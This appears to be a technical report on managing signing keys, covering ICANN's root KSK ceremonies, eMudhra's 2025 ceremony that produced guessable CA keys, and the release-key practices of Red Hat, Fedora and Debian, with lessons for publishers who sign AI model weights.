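Although a ceremony normally requires three crypto officers, they can't physically prevent ICANN from using the KSK. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes if the officers can't attend and the current signatures are about to expire. The officers still make it difficult for ICANN or a group of its employees to use the key secretly, because staff must film the drilling, and the drilled boxes and opened bags would be hard to explain away.

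### The work and the number of people

According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, ceremonies usually take place four times a year. Under the 2022 procedure, a signing needs at least nine people: the administrator, two internal witnesses, two safe controllers, a system administrator and three crypto officers. Four crypto officers attended Ceremony 57, one more than the minimum. Initialising the first HSM of a new set takes 20 people, including all seven shareholders. IANA needs at least 35 appointments to fill every role at both sites, 21 of them for outside volunteers.

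The timetable for Ceremony 60 allowed five hours, or seven with check-in, lunch and debriefing. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 57* allowed four hours, and its *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) allowed four and a half. IANA's key manager, Foley (2025), announced the date of Ceremony 60 almost six months ahead and reserved the following day in case of problems.

A five-hour ceremony with nine people takes 45 person-hours, so four ceremonies of that length take about 180 person-hours a year. This excludes travel, preparing scripts, testing new equipment and the yearly audit. IANA's ceremony pages and procedures include no cost figures. Two guarded facilities on opposite coasts probably cost far more than the participants' time.

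Small departures from the script are common. LACNIC's crypto officer wrote that Ceremony 57 was the first without one in their two years in the role. Participants record each departure, and the administrator decides what to do after consulting the internal witness. Even so, IANA (2026) reported that the latest audit of the root key was the sixteenth in a row without exceptions, meaning the auditor found that the controls worked as described.

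### A jammed safe and a pandemic

In February 2020, the lock on one of the El Segundo safes failed shortly before a ceremony. IANA postponed the ceremony by several days while locksmiths drilled the safe open. The people who knew the combination were available, so a larger quorum would not have helped.

The delay did not disrupt the DNS because IANA works well ahead. Its procedure requires each ceremony to take place at least 33 days before the quarter it covers. Ceremony 60 took place 49 days before 1 April, which left 16 days for repairs before IANA's deadline. IANA also had a second site with working equipment. Under the procedure for a lost combination, staff force the safe open before a witness, check its contents, record what they did and repair the lock. IANA has since held separate sessions to maintain the equipment safe, including one alongside Ceremony 57 and another alongside Ceremony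 61.

The pandemic was harder to deal with because it affected both sites and most of the volunteers at once. A quorum calculation that treats absences as independent misses this kind of shared cause. On 7 April 2020, IANA changed its policy so that it could make signatures further ahead than usual. At a ceremony later that month, it signed keys for nine months instead of three, so volunteers did not need to travel again that year. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) reports that ceremonies with remote attendance continued in 2021 and that normal ones resumed in 2022.

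Both measures weakened a safeguard. The disaster procedure lets crypto officers send their deposit-box keys to IANA in sealed packaging. Once the keys arrive, IANA employees can open the boxes themselves, and the officers can only watch. Signing early produces signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead, which the policy normally forbids. Someone who stole a zone-signing key along with signatures for later quarters could exploit the key for longer. IANA therefore has to keep the extra signatures in sealed bags or encrypted storage until they come within the 180 days.

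A model publisher can't sign a model that doesn't exist yet, but it can prepare for a missed ceremony in a similar way. At one ceremony, it can certify subordinate keys for the next two or three years and lock away the later certificates.

### The HSM that went out of production

A more lasting problem arose in April 2023, when IANA learned that the maker of the Keyper PLUS, the HSM that held the KSK, would stop producing it and had no successor planned. That same month, IANA had begun replacing the KSK with a new key made on Keyper hardware.

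According to ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024), it could not move the root key to another brand of HSM because the Keyper, as a protection against theft, cannot export a private key in a form that another maker's HSM can import. ICANN had bought enough spare Keypers to continue for many years, but it expected the manufacturer's support to end and thought it unwise to rely on them for longer than necessary. It abandoned the unused key it had made in 2023 and made a new one, KSK-2024, on the Thales Luna USB HSM 7 in 2024.

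The choice of a new HSM forced ICANN to relax its certification rule. The Keyper was certified at Level 4 of FIPS 140-2, the highest level, but the Luna was under review for only Level 3 of the newer FIPS 140-3. ICANN reasoned that the main benefit of Level 4 was active tamper monitoring, which needs constant power, and that long-life batteries could become a single point of failure in a device that spends most of its time in a safe. It also argued that it would respond to a break-in in the same way at either level. This second argument is less convincing because, although ICANN would have to replace the key in both cases, a thief might get more out of a stolen Level 3 device in the meantime. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) confirms that the rules now accept FIPS 140-3 Level 3 and lists a wider choice of vendors as a benefit.

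The new hardware also changed the credentials each role holds. On the Keyper, authorising a signature and decrypting a backup required different kinds of credential. The Luna uses one domain key for both, so ICANN planned to give the recovery shareholders the same four types of credential as the crypto officers. The credentials at the two sites also became identical, which ICANN accepted because each officer's deposit-box key still works at only one site. ICANN's plan called for all seven East Coast crypto officers and all seven shareholders to attend the setup of the first Lunas in person.

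A model publisher faces the same risk with any HSM that can't export its keys to a rival's product. Buying spares gains time, as it did for ICANN. A publisher could also start with two root keys on HSMs from different makers and have users' software trust both. If one product line ended, the other root would already be in place. But an attacker could then deceive users by compromising either key.

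### Two and a half years to replace a key

ICANN put KSK-2024 into use on 11 October 2026, about two and a half years after making it. Most of that time went into distributing the public key. When the KSK changes, every name server that checks signatures must update its own copy (CircleID, *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*, 2023).

Many servers add a new root key automatically. The old key signs a list that includes the new one, and a server that sees the new key there for 30 days adds it to the keys it trusts. According to *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026), ICANN published KSK-2024 in the root zone on 11 January 2025, servers began to trust it on 10 February, and the old key is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027 and removed on 22 March. ICANN originally planned this replacement for 2021, but the pandemic and then the discontinuation of the Keyper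 hardware security module delayed it by five years.

ICANN had no reliable count of who was ready for the new key, KSK-2024. Wessels and Arends found that more than 95 percent of the servers that report their trusted keys had it after about 500 days. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) measured users, with adverts that made their browsers look up special test names. Among users whose servers check signatures, it found that fewer than 20 percent had servers with the new key. APNIC considered that result improbable, and the method was probably at fault, because the figure fell from 17 to 12 percent when APNIC added one more test name. Wessels and Arends's figure is more believable, but it leaves out servers that don't report and doesn't account for how many people use each server.

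JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, relays ICANN's statement of 15 October that the switch to the new KSK had finished as planned. ICANN was still assessing reports that some systems had been affected. About 3.5 percent of reporting servers still had the first KSK in their lists in July 2026, seven years after ICANN revoked it.

If the key were stolen, there would be no time for a schedule like this. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) says that its recovery procedures can restore essential operations within 48 hours, including generating and publishing a new KSK. Users would take much longer to start trusting the new key. They could no longer rely on the old key's signature to verify it, because the thief could use the old key to sign a false one.

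Model publishers have fewer tools for replacing a root key than ICANN does. DNS servers can automatically adopt a new root key, and ICANN has at least some reports of which ones have done so. A user who saved NVIDIA's certificate for checking models, for example, would have to find out about a replacement and download it. But a user with an outdated certificate would only see a failed check on a new model, while a DNS server with an outdated key can cut off everyone who depends on it. A model publisher can therefore introduce a new root key more quickly than ICANN, if it signs the new key with the old one and publishes both well before the change.

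### What a model publisher could copy

Much of the routine is inexpensive. Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that runs DNS services and has held smaller ceremonies, has ground rules that would suit almost any organisation. The administrator reads each step aloud before doing it, and a witness writes down the time and initials it. Anyone who notices a mistake should interrupt, and the participants agree on a solution before they continue. The witness records any significant departure on a separate form. Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2014) also uses three cards and the same public PIN as the DNS root.

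A model publisher could also copy the numbered bags, the separate safe for credentials, the published software image, the hash comparison through a second channel, and the yearly check of recovery shares. It wouldn't need a ceremony every quarter. If it certified one subordinate key a year, five people could probably do the work in half a day, or about 20 person-hours. Two safes in two offices would protect against a fire or a jammed lock without the expense of purpose-built rooms.

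A 21-day signature is too short-lived for the releases themselves. A name server fetches fresh signatures all the time, but someone may check a model years after downloading it. The publisher can instead limit how long each subordinate key may sign new releases, and use trusted timestamps to keep the signatures on older releases valid.

ICANN involves the 21 volunteers and broadcasts the ceremonies live because governments and companies around the world that don't trust one another, or ICANN, all depend on the same root key and can't easily choose a different one. A model's users already trust its publisher to train the model, so they gain less from having outsiders control the signing key. Volunteers with deposit-box keys also couldn't tell whether the weights contained a backdoor. They have no contractual duty to attend, whereas a publisher can make attendance part of an employee's job.

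Employees share an employer, though, and the same manager could pressure them. One outside witness, such as an auditor, would reduce that risk at a modest cost. The publisher could also release the script, the HSM model and the key's fingerprint, which is more than NVIDIA has disclosed about its model-signing key. Nobody can tell from watching a ceremony, or a recording of it, whether the HSM generated a truly random key. In 2025, for example, the certificate company eMudhra completed a ceremony whose keys turned out to be guessable.

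## eMudhra: a 2025 ceremony that produced guessable keys

eMudhra is an Indian certificate authority (CA), a company that signs certificates to vouch for the identity of websites and software makers. Browsers and operating systems trusted its root keys, and therefore any subordinate key that those roots certified. On 30 April 2025, eMudhra held a key ceremony for new subordinate keys. Eight of the private keys it certified turned out to be numbers between 4 and 237. An independent researcher who uses the name Wayne reported them on 17 October 2026, almost 18 months later.

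The HSMs generated sound keys, but a script then damaged copies of them, and eMudhra certified the damaged copies by mistake. Early advisories had wrongly blamed poor randomness. eMudhra explained the error in an incident report posted on 10 November 2026 to *eMudhra* (2026), the case's entry in Mozilla's public bug tracker. *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (The Hacker News, 2026) and *eMudhra security incident* (Mahadik, 2026) summarise that report in detail. A model publisher could make the same mistake, because it may use the same type of key and may one day want to move it to another manufacturer's HSM.

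### Why eMudhra wanted to move the keys

The ceremony produced 16 subordinate keys, eight elliptic-curve and eight RSA, for eMudhra's American and Dutch companies. Some customers needed their data to stay in the United States or Europe, according to an eMudhra comment reproduced in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026). The keys therefore had to end up in data centres there.

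eMudhra had Utimaco HSMs at its existing site and planned to use Crypto4A HSMs at the new ones. According to Mahadik, supply-chain problems would have delayed shipping the hardware, and a browser rule on new subordinate CAs was due to take effect on 15 June 2025. Before then, eMudhra also wanted Sectigo, another CA, to cross-sign its keys, which means certifying them under Sectigo's own root. It decided to generate the keys at the existing site in April and transfer them later.

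ICANN faced a similar incompatibility when its HSM maker stopped production, and it made a new root key on the new hardware. eMudhra's HSMs allowed a transfer, but not easily, so its operations team wrote a Python script to do it.

### How the script damaged the keys

1. The Utimaco HSM generated the 16 key pairs correctly.
2. The script wrapped (encrypted) each private key for transport and unwrapped it again. This was a rehearsal for the real transfer in July. eMudhra switched off the HSM's FIPS-approved mode for it, as an approved exception to its usual procedure.
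3. The script read each private key into the memory of the ceremony computer and used that copy to create a new key in the HSM. For the eight elliptic-curve keys, one line of code kept only the first byte of the private key.
4. The HSM now held two keys for each CA, with almost identical labels. The staff used the rebuilt keys in the certificate requests. eMudhra's root signed them, and the same requests went to Sectigo.

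A mistake like the one in step 3 is easy to make. In Python, for example, adding `[0]` after the name of a byte string returns only its first byte, as a number from 0 to 255, and the code still runs without an error.

ABP Live's *eMudhra Apologises For Weak Crypto Keys, Announces Independent Security Review* lists the eight resulting keys as 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. Their average is about 127, which is what one would expect from the first bytes of random numbers. Eight values can't prove much, but they fit eMudhra's claim that the original keys were sound. There was about a 3% chance that at least one of the eight first bytes would be zero. The rebuilt key would then have been invalid and the HSM should have rejected it, which might have exposed the bug immediately.

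### Finding the private key in 255 trials

An elliptic-curve private key is a whole number, *d*. The P-384 standard, which eMudhra used, specifies a starting point *G* on a curve and a rule for adding points. The public key is *Q* = *dG*, the point reached by adding up *d* copies of *G*. Calculating *Q* from *d* takes a fraction of a second. But if *d* is a random number of up to 116 digits, the best known method for recovering it from *Q* on ordinary computers takes about 2¹⁹² steps. A billion computers, each performing a billion steps per second, would need about 2 × 10³² years.

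If *d* is below 256, an attacker can find it in at most 255 trials by calculating *G*, 2*G*, 3*G* and so on, and comparing each point with the public key. For the website CA whose private key was 4, the fourth point matches. The Hacker News recovered all eight private keys from the public certificates.

Six of the eight keys could certify websites and two could certify software makers. An attacker who worked out one of the six could have issued a certificate for any domain, such as a bank's, and used it to impersonate the site to software that trusted eMudhra. This would have been equivalent to stealing the key, but the attacker would not have needed to enter a building or break into a computer.

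### Why the ceremony and the audits missed it

The weak keys worked normally. ECDSA, the signature method for these keys, produces valid signatures with any private key from 1 upwards, and the public key for private key 4, the point 4*G*, looks as random as any other. The certificates also passed linting, an automated check of their format and contents.

The HSMs followed the script and gave the number 4 the same protection as a sound key. A FIPS certificate would not have helped, because it covers a module only in its approved mode, which eMudhra had turned off.

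Witnesses can confirm that the staff followed the ceremony script, but the mistake was in the software that the script told them to run. A larger quorum would not have caught the mistake, because the program finished without an error. A second entry in the bug tracker, also titled Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2025), concerns the late disclosure of 24 certificates from that day. eMudhra missed the deadline because a second employee needed extra time to check them against internal and external rules. That independent review did not reveal that the certificates contained the wrong keys.

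The certificates then passed two cycles of WebTrust, the audit scheme that browser makers rely on for CAs. iTnews quotes eMudhra as admitting that nothing in the ceremony tested the keys' strength or compared the certified keys with the originals. eMudhra added that the Baseline Requirements, the rules browsers impose on CAs, did not require either check. Auditors of a ceremony mostly examine whether the CA followed its stated procedures. For example, the report by Digital Age Strategies (2024) on an earlier eMudhra root key ceremony includes a statement by eMudhra's management about what the company did. Such an audit can find a missing witness or an unlocked safe, but it won't necessarily find a bug in a procedure that everyone followed. The clean audits of the DNS root key have a similar limit, although outsiders can also inspect that ceremony's software and logs.

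The industry had thought about weak keys, but mainly customers' keys. In draft rules, the CA/Browser Forum (2022), where CAs and browser makers agree on requirements, told CAs to reject certificate requests containing keys with known weaknesses. No one ran an equivalent test on eMudhra's own keys.

Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, called the failure negligence in NDTV's *eMudhra Security Lapse Raises Questions Over Audits, Cybersecurity Oversight*. He argued that the Indian regulator that receives eMudhra's audit reports should disclose what it had reviewed. The charge of negligence seems fair, since the missing checks would have taken almost no effort. But the rules didn't require them, so another CA could have passed its audits with the same flaw.

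### The warning in May 2025

eMudhra had a good chance to discover the problem one month after the ceremony. On 29 May 2025, it published certificate revocation lists (CRLs), the signed lists of certificates that a CA has cancelled, for the six new website CAs. The signatures were invalid. Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2025), the tracker entry on the faulty lists, shows that Sectigo noticed and sent an email on 3 June, which eMudhra's mail filter quarantined. Sectigo wrote again on 5 June, and eMudhra published corrected lists within about 12 hours.

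The company blamed an "incorrect CA key configuration". It had almost certainly signed the lists with the original, sound keys, while the certificates contained the public halves of the guessable ones. It solved the immediate problem by signing the lists again with the guessable keys, which matched the certificates.

eMudhra knew by then that each list had a signature from a key that did not match its certificate. It traced this to a manual process, automated that process and added a check that every new signature verifies. Mozilla's staff closed the entry in July. But nobody established why the HSM contained two different keys for the same CA. The new check could not help either, because a signature from a weak key verifies perfectly against the weak key's own certificate.

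### Which checks would have worked

| Check | Would it have caught the eMudhra error? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a test message with the moved key and verify it with the original public key | Yes | A key that was weak from the start |
| Compare the public key in the certificate request with the one recorded at generation | Yes | A key that was weak from the start |
| Compare the public key with the first 255 multiples of *G* | Yes | Weak keys of 256 or more |
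| Verify a signature against the key's own certificate | No | Any weak or wrong key with a matching certificate |
| Lint the certificate | No | Any weak key that looks normal |

Mahadik reports that eMudhra concluded either a strength test or a comparison of public keys would have caught the error. The comparison is more useful for a transfer because it detects any change to the key. If the script had kept eight bytes instead of one, the private key would have been far above 255, so the short table would not have contained it, but an attacker could still have found it in several billion steps, which is practical on an ordinary computer. The public key would also have changed, which a comparison would have shown immediately.

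Comparing the original with the copy can't detect a faulty random number generator, since both would be equally weak. The table of multiples is an easy extra test for the most extreme cases, and takes up about 12 KB if it stores only one coordinate of each point.

The verifier must check the test signature against the public key recorded when the HSM first generated the pair. Many HSMs store the public and private keys as separate objects, so a copied public key can look correct even if the private key stored with it has changed. The faulty revocation lists were in effect an accidental version of this test, and they failed verification.

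An independent review of the script might also have worked, but a reviewer can miss one wrong line just as its author can. Rehearsing with disposable keys and comparing the results would have been more reliable. Hochstein notes the irony that a test introduced the vulnerability, and he sees the case as a reminder that every added requirement, even a security one, brings complexity and risk. The more specific mistake was rehearsing on the real keys and leaving the results next to the originals.

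### RSA keys in ordinary memory

On 19 October 2026, eMudhra wrote that the eight RSA keys from the ceremony had gone through a different part of the script and were unaffected. It withdrew that assurance in November. The script had not shortened the RSA keys, but it had read their private parts into the memory of a Python process on the ceremony computer. eMudhra could not show that this complied with its own rules on moving keys into and out of HSMs, and the computer's logs and files were inconclusive.

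The two summaries of the incident report differ slightly on when this happened. The Hacker News describes it as part of the April rehearsal. Mahadik also mentions the rehearsal but places the possible mishandling in July, when eMudhra improvised an import because the destination HSM's standard PKCS #11 interface had not worked.

eMudhra revoked the eight RSA CAs on 7 November. They had issued 195 certificates on the company's list, including some for universities and a county. It gave the reason for revocation as "cessation of operation", and participants in the bug tracker asked why it had not chosen "key compromise", the reason that fits a key that may have leaked.

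Nobody has shown that anyone copied an RSA key. According to Mahadik, the script ran on an isolated computer, which makes remote theft unlikely, and guessing a sound RSA key is not practical. The RSA keys were therefore at much less risk than a private key of 4, but once a key has been in ordinary memory, its owner can no longer rely on the HSM as evidence that only one copy exists. Replacing a subordinate key is usually easier than trying to prove that nobody copied it.

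### Blocking the keys

Mozilla added the six website CAs to Firefox's block list on 17 October 2026, and eMudhra revoked all eight weak CAs the next day. Mozilla later removed the six CAs' root from its list of trusted roots. Sectigo revoked its cross-signatures.

Software outside browsers took longer to protect. Programs written in the Go language don't check for revoked certificates by default and don't read browsers' block lists. The Hacker News' *Go Issues Emergency Update Blocking Eight CA Keys Over Undisclosed Security Concerns* (2026) reports that the Go team built the hashes of the eight public keys into new versions of the language on 20 October. This also blocked cross-signed copies of the certificates, because they contain the same public keys. But developers had to rebuild their programs before users were protected. iTnews reports that Apple blocked the certificates in Safari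 and Mail in October, but command-line tools such as curl and git kept trusting them until a later macOS update.

eMudhra (2026) announced on 22 October that it would leave the global website-certificate business. Google and Mozilla decided to let existing certificates from eMudhra's older roots expire. Microsoft planned to remove all ten remaining eMudhra roots from 16 November, and eMudhra said Apple would stop trusting them on 30 November. Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust* gives the company's estimate that about 30,000 certificates might have to move to other chains. The business made up only about 1% of eMudhra's revenue, but Singh (2026), in *After certificate-key flaw, CERT-In flags fresh vulnerability in eMudhra*, reports that its shares fell 40% in two days.

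### Was anyone attacked?

No confirmed misuse of the weak keys is publicly known. eMudhra says that the eight CAs had not issued any publicly trusted certificates to customers and that nobody broke into its systems. The second claim is not very reassuring, because an attacker needed only a public certificate.

The best evidence on whether anyone exploited the keys comes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Most browsers require website certificates to appear in these logs. Biometric Update reports that the logs had shown no sign of exploitation, but the researchers warned that many other programs accept unlogged certificates. An attacker could have targeted those programs without leaving a public record. The logs are also little help with the two code-signing CAs, because the browser rules cover only website certificates.

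eMudhra hired KPMG to review the incident, with a target date of 4 December 2026. On 1 December, according to Asianet Newsable's *eMudhra Hires KPMG to Assess Security Incident and Boost Controls*, its co-founder said that the work was continuing and that he expected the report soon. The small private keys are beyond dispute, because anyone can recalculate them. The explanation of how they arose still rests mainly on eMudhra's own investigation, which had already been wrong about the RSA keys once.

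### Moving a model release key to another HSM

The same flaw could affect signed model weights. The model-signing tool accepts P-384 keys, and a signature made with the private key 4 would pass its check. An attacker who guessed such a key could sign a doctored model offline without the publisher knowing. Mozilla and Apple could block eMudhra's keys in software they control, but a model publisher would have to persuade each user to stop trusting a certificate they had already saved.

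A publisher with an offline root key rarely needs to move a subordinate key. It can generate a new one inside the new HSM, take only the public key to the root and have the root certify it. eMudhra could have done this too if the new sites had been ready before its deadline.

Moving a root key, or the only release key of a small publisher, may be worth the risk because users have already saved its public half. The publisher could do it as follows:

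1. Transfer a disposable key between the two models of HSM first, ideally before buying the second one. If the private key has to pass through ordinary memory, choose another method or another HSM.
2. Record the fingerprint of the real public key when the original HSM generates the pair, and give copies to the witnesses.
3. Wrap the real key in the old HSM and unwrap it inside the new one, with both in their approved modes.
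4. Have the new HSM sign a fresh random message. On a separate computer, verify the signature with the public key from step 2.
5. Before the root signs any certificate request, compare the public key in the request with the recorded fingerprint. Labels are not enough to identify a key.
6. Delete every test key and temporary copy, then list the contents of both HSMs and account for each remaining key.

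The same test signature is useful after restoring a backup, even to an HSM from the same manufacturer. Without it, the publisher might discover that the backup restores the wrong key only after the original device has failed.

These steps add perhaps an hour to a ceremony. They can't show whether someone copied the key during the move, so the publisher still needs an offline computer and witnesses. Outsiders can also run the weakness test by comparing the elliptic-curve key in a publisher's certificate with the first 255 multiples of *G*, which takes less than a second.

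## Red Hat, Fedora and Debian: release keys of Linux distributors

A Linux distributor collects thousands of programs and publishes each as a file called a package, which anyone can download, often from mirrors that strangers run. Users' machines come with the distributor's public key and use it to check downloads. A publisher of open model weights is in much the same position, since its files are also large, public and in circulation for years. Red Hat does both, and signs some Granite models with its ordinary product key.

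Red Hat sells Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) to companies and sponsors Fedora, a free community-developed distribution. Debian is an independent volunteer project.

### Red Hat's move from a file to an HSM

From 1999 to the end of 2006, Red Hat signed its packages with a key that it kept in a passphrase-protected file on a hard disk. Cox (2007), a member of the company's security team, explained the problem in *New Red Hat Signing Keys*. Anyone authorised to sign could also read the key, so a dishonest employee could leave with a copy. An intruder on the internal network might capture both the file and the passphrase.

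In December 2006, Red Hat created a new release key inside nCipher HSMs. It found no ready-made product that connected its packaging tools to an HSM, so Cox wrote patches to do this. Signers now identified themselves with their existing company logins, and Red Hat could withdraw a person's signing rights as soon as they changed jobs. The 1999 key stayed in use for updates to older products, including RHEL 4.

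Red Hat's *Product Signing Keys* lists a second release key, dated October 2009, which came into use with RHEL 6. Cox (2010) writes in *Why Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6 has a new package signing key* that the company wanted a longer key and a stronger hash function, although the flaws in the older functions did not yet threaten packages. Red Hat added a third release key in the autumn of 2024, but only to sign alongside the 15-year-old second key. The list does not label each key as hardware or software, but Cox's posts confirm that HSMs held the 2006 key and the release and beta keys for RHEL 6.

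Red Hat made a separate "auxiliary" key in case it lost its HSMs. Staff generated it on a new computer with no network connection, printed the private key and its passphrase, stored the two printouts in different places and destroyed the electronic copies. The public key comes with RHEL, so customers' machines would immediately accept updates signed with the auxiliary key. Red Hat created further auxiliary keys in 2018 and 2022 for RHEL 8 and 9, but does not state in its list of keys whether they are also on paper.

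Depending on an HSM maker to stay in business caused ICANN some trouble with the DNS root. A paper key avoids this dependence, but anyone who finds both printouts has a key that every customer's machine trusts. A model publisher that gives users two public keys from the start could keep the second private key on paper in the same way.

### The August 2008 intrusion at Fedora

On 12 August 2008, a scheduled job failed on a Fedora server, and administrators investigating the failure found that somebody had altered the installed software. *An update on the Fedora August 2008 intrusion* (Frields, 2009), published seven months later, gives the fullest account. The intruder had copied an administrator's SSH key, a file used to log in to servers, from a computer outside Fedora. The key had no passphrase, and the intruder had probably obtained the administrator's password as well.

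The intruder used this account to build altered versions of OpenSSH, which handles remote logins, and rpm, which Fedora used to sign packages. The altered OpenSSH could record its users' passphrases. The next person to sign a package with the altered rpm would have given the intruder the passphrase for the release key.

Nobody entered the passphrase while the altered software was installed. Fedora's last signing session had ended at 01:00 UTC, and the intruder installed the altered OpenSSH at 08:10 and the altered rpm at 22:31. The job failed at 22:51, and administrators were investigating two minutes later. They disconnected the server from the network early the next morning. Fedora therefore concluded that the intruder never had the passphrase, though it was lucky that an error message alerted administrators only 20 minutes after rpm was altered.

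It is less clear whether the intruder could have copied the encrypted key file. Frields writes that the key was on a system the intruder could reach, but that the investigation found no reason to think the intruder had accessed it. The timeline in Fedora's report suggests the file was there only until the last signing session, which was almost seven hours before the intruder's first recorded action. Even with a copy of the file, the intruder would have had to guess the passphrase.

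### Signed Trojan horses at Red Hat

Red Hat found an intrusion into its own systems in the same week. In Red Hat's *[RHSA-2008:0855-01] Critical* (2008), issued on 22 August, the company disclosed that the intruder had signed a small number of OpenSSH packages for RHEL 4 and RHEL 5. Red Hat's *CVE-2008-3844* describes the modification as a Trojan horse with unknown effects. As of 27 August, nobody was known to be distributing the packages.

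Red Hat was confident that its own update network had never carried the malicious packages, so the warning was mainly for people who got RHEL software elsewhere. It released new OpenSSH packages and the *OpenSSH blacklist script* (2008), which checks a machine for the malicious ones. Users needed the script because the malicious packages would have passed the ordinary signature check.

The notices don't explain how the intruder obtained the signatures. According to the script's web page, the intruder was able to "get" the packages signed, which suggests key misuse. RHEL 5 packages were normally signed with the 2006 key, so the HSM probably kept that key from being stolen but still signed a Trojan horse with it.

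Only Fedora changed its key. Frields (2008) explained in *Infrastructure report, 2008-08-22 UTC 1200* that there was no definitive evidence of a compromise, but that users depend heavily on the signature because outside mirrors distribute Fedora's packages. Red Hat's customers were also protected by their update program, which checked that it was connected to a genuine Red Hat server. Red Hat's key list contains no replacement release key from 2008, and Red Hat continued to sign updates with both its 1999 and 2006 keys.

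This decision was reasonable for the 2006 key, since an intruder who had used the HSM could not have copied the key out of it. It is harder to defend for the 1999 key, which normally signed RHEL 4 packages and had existed, at least until 2007, as a file that signers could copy. Even if Red Hat had since moved that key into an HSM, earlier copies could have remained. Red Hat's notices did not address this possibility.

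Changing the key took Fedora weeks. *Fedora distributes new keys* (Edge, 2008) describes how the project published a last set of updates, signed with the old key, that contained the new public key. It then re-signed all the updates for Fedora 8 and 9 and started re-signing the packages from the original releases. Users were supposed to compare the new key's fingerprint with the one on Fedora's website by hand. Those who skipped this step trusted the new key because the old key had signed it, which is unsafe if a thief has the old key.

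Re-signing would be easier for a model publisher than it was for Fedora, because the publisher's signatures are separate files. An RPM signature is stored inside the package, so Fedora's mirrors had to copy every re-signed package.

Fedora rebuilt its servers almost from scratch, which took nearly three more weeks after the first week. It made users change their passwords and SSH keys, required administrators to protect their SSH keys with passphrases, and added intrusion detection software. It also began replacing the way it signed packages.

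### How Fedora's signing server works

By July 2009, according to Zhou (2009), in *Proposed setup for sigul bridge/server for review*, Fedora was setting up a signing service called Sigul. It uses three computers. The signer works at a client, the key is on an isolated server, and a bridge passes messages between them. Fedora's design document describes a signature roughly as follows:

1. The server connects out to the bridge and waits. It accepts no incoming connections, so an attacker on the internet has nothing to connect to.
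2. The client connects to the bridge and identifies its user with a certificate. The bridge checks that the user belongs to the group allowed to sign.
3. Inside this connection, the client opens a second encrypted connection that ends at the server. The bridge relays it but can't read it. The client uses it to send the user's passphrase and to authenticate the request.
4. If the package is in Koji, Fedora's build system, the bridge can fetch it and add it to the request. The client's part of the request includes a checksum, which is meant to stop the bridge from substituting another package.
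5. The server checks the passphrase, unlocks the key, signs and returns only the signature. It logs the request and sends a copy of the log to another computer.
6. The bridge logs the request too, and stores the signature in Koji or passes it to the client. The server disconnects and starts a new process for the next request.

Each user has a separate passphrase for each key. The release key is encrypted under a random passphrase that no user knows. For every authorised user, the server stores a copy of this random passphrase, encrypted under that user's passphrase. To add a colleague, the key's administrator enters their passphrase, which the server uses to decrypt the random passphrase before encrypting a new copy for the colleague. When someone leaves, Fedora can withdraw their access without changing the release key, because that person never had the key or the passphrase that unlocks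 it.

In this design the release key is still software. The server has to decrypt it to sign, so it is briefly in ordinary memory. An HSM changes what an attacker gains from the server but makes little difference elsewhere:

| Attacker controls | Key in software on the server | Key in an HSM attached to the server |
|---|---|---|
| A signer's computer | Can get files signed until someone revokes the user's access | The same |
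| The bridge | Can block signing, but can't read passphrases or alter requests | The same |
| The server | Can capture a passphrase at the next request, then decrypt and copy the key | Can capture a passphrase and request signatures, but can't copy the key |

An HSM also complicates backups. Fedora's design document leaves open whether copying the whole server would be enough, but that copy would not include a key stored in an HSM.

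The first row matters most for everyday security. The designers recognised that a signer could approve a package without downloading or checking it, and that an attacker could steal the signer's credentials. They asked whether the server should wait for requests from two different users but left the question open.

Fedora still used Sigul in 2026, although the software was becoming outdated. *The future of artifact signing in Fedora*, a post on the project's discussion forum, warned that Sigul depends on an unmaintained library that Fedora 42 does not include. The summary of *Artifact Signing in Fedora* (2026), a talk at the project's June conference, Flock to Fedora, also argued that it was time to upgrade.

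The likely successor is Siguldry, which Docs.rs' *Crate siguldry* still calls experimental. It keeps the three computers but sends all traffic between client and server through the inner encrypted connection, and it can use keys in an HSM. jcline (2026) added version 0.6.0 and a PKCS #11 module to Fedora 44 in *FEDORA-2026-073e0aead6*. A model publisher should expect to replace its signing software at least once during the life of a long-lived key, so it helps if the key doesn't depend on that software's storage format.

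### Debian's archive keys and split backups

Debian signs an index instead of each package. The index points to further lists, which contain the hash of every package in the archive, so one signature can protect tens of thousands of packages, much as a manifest covers every file in a model.

Debian's archive team uses an automatic key to sign the indexes of all its current distributions. Stable releases, the versions meant for general use, also get a signature from a key made for that release alone. Debian used to introduce a new automatic key every year but now does so once per release. It lists the keys for Debian 11, 12 and 13 as all active.

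One member of Debian's archive team generates a new key. The others confirm its fingerprint by telephone and then sign it with their own keys. Debian publishes the new key in its packages well before using it, so users avoid the hurried switch that Fedora's users went through. Each person on the team when the key is generated can revoke it later.

Debian's backup procedure dates from early 2009. The project already had ordinary backups of the key but wanted another in case something affected every copy on its own machines (*FTPMaster key backup/recovery procedure*, 2009). It encrypted the key with a passphrase several kilobytes long and split the passphrase using Shamir's method. The archive team now describes a simpler version that splits the secret key itself into five shares, any three of which can restore it.

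Debian also splits a revocation certificate into shares. The certificate is a ready-made statement that cancels the key, for use if Debian loses the key and can no longer produce one. In June 2009, Debian reduced the number of shares in the certificate from 20 to 12 and the number needed to recover it from 10 to 7 (Debian, 2009). A publisher can reasonably set a lower threshold for a revocation certificate than for the key, because someone who misuses the certificate can cause a lot of disruption but can't sign a false release. Debian's key-generation script names the holders of both kinds of share and encrypts the revocation shares for their holders.

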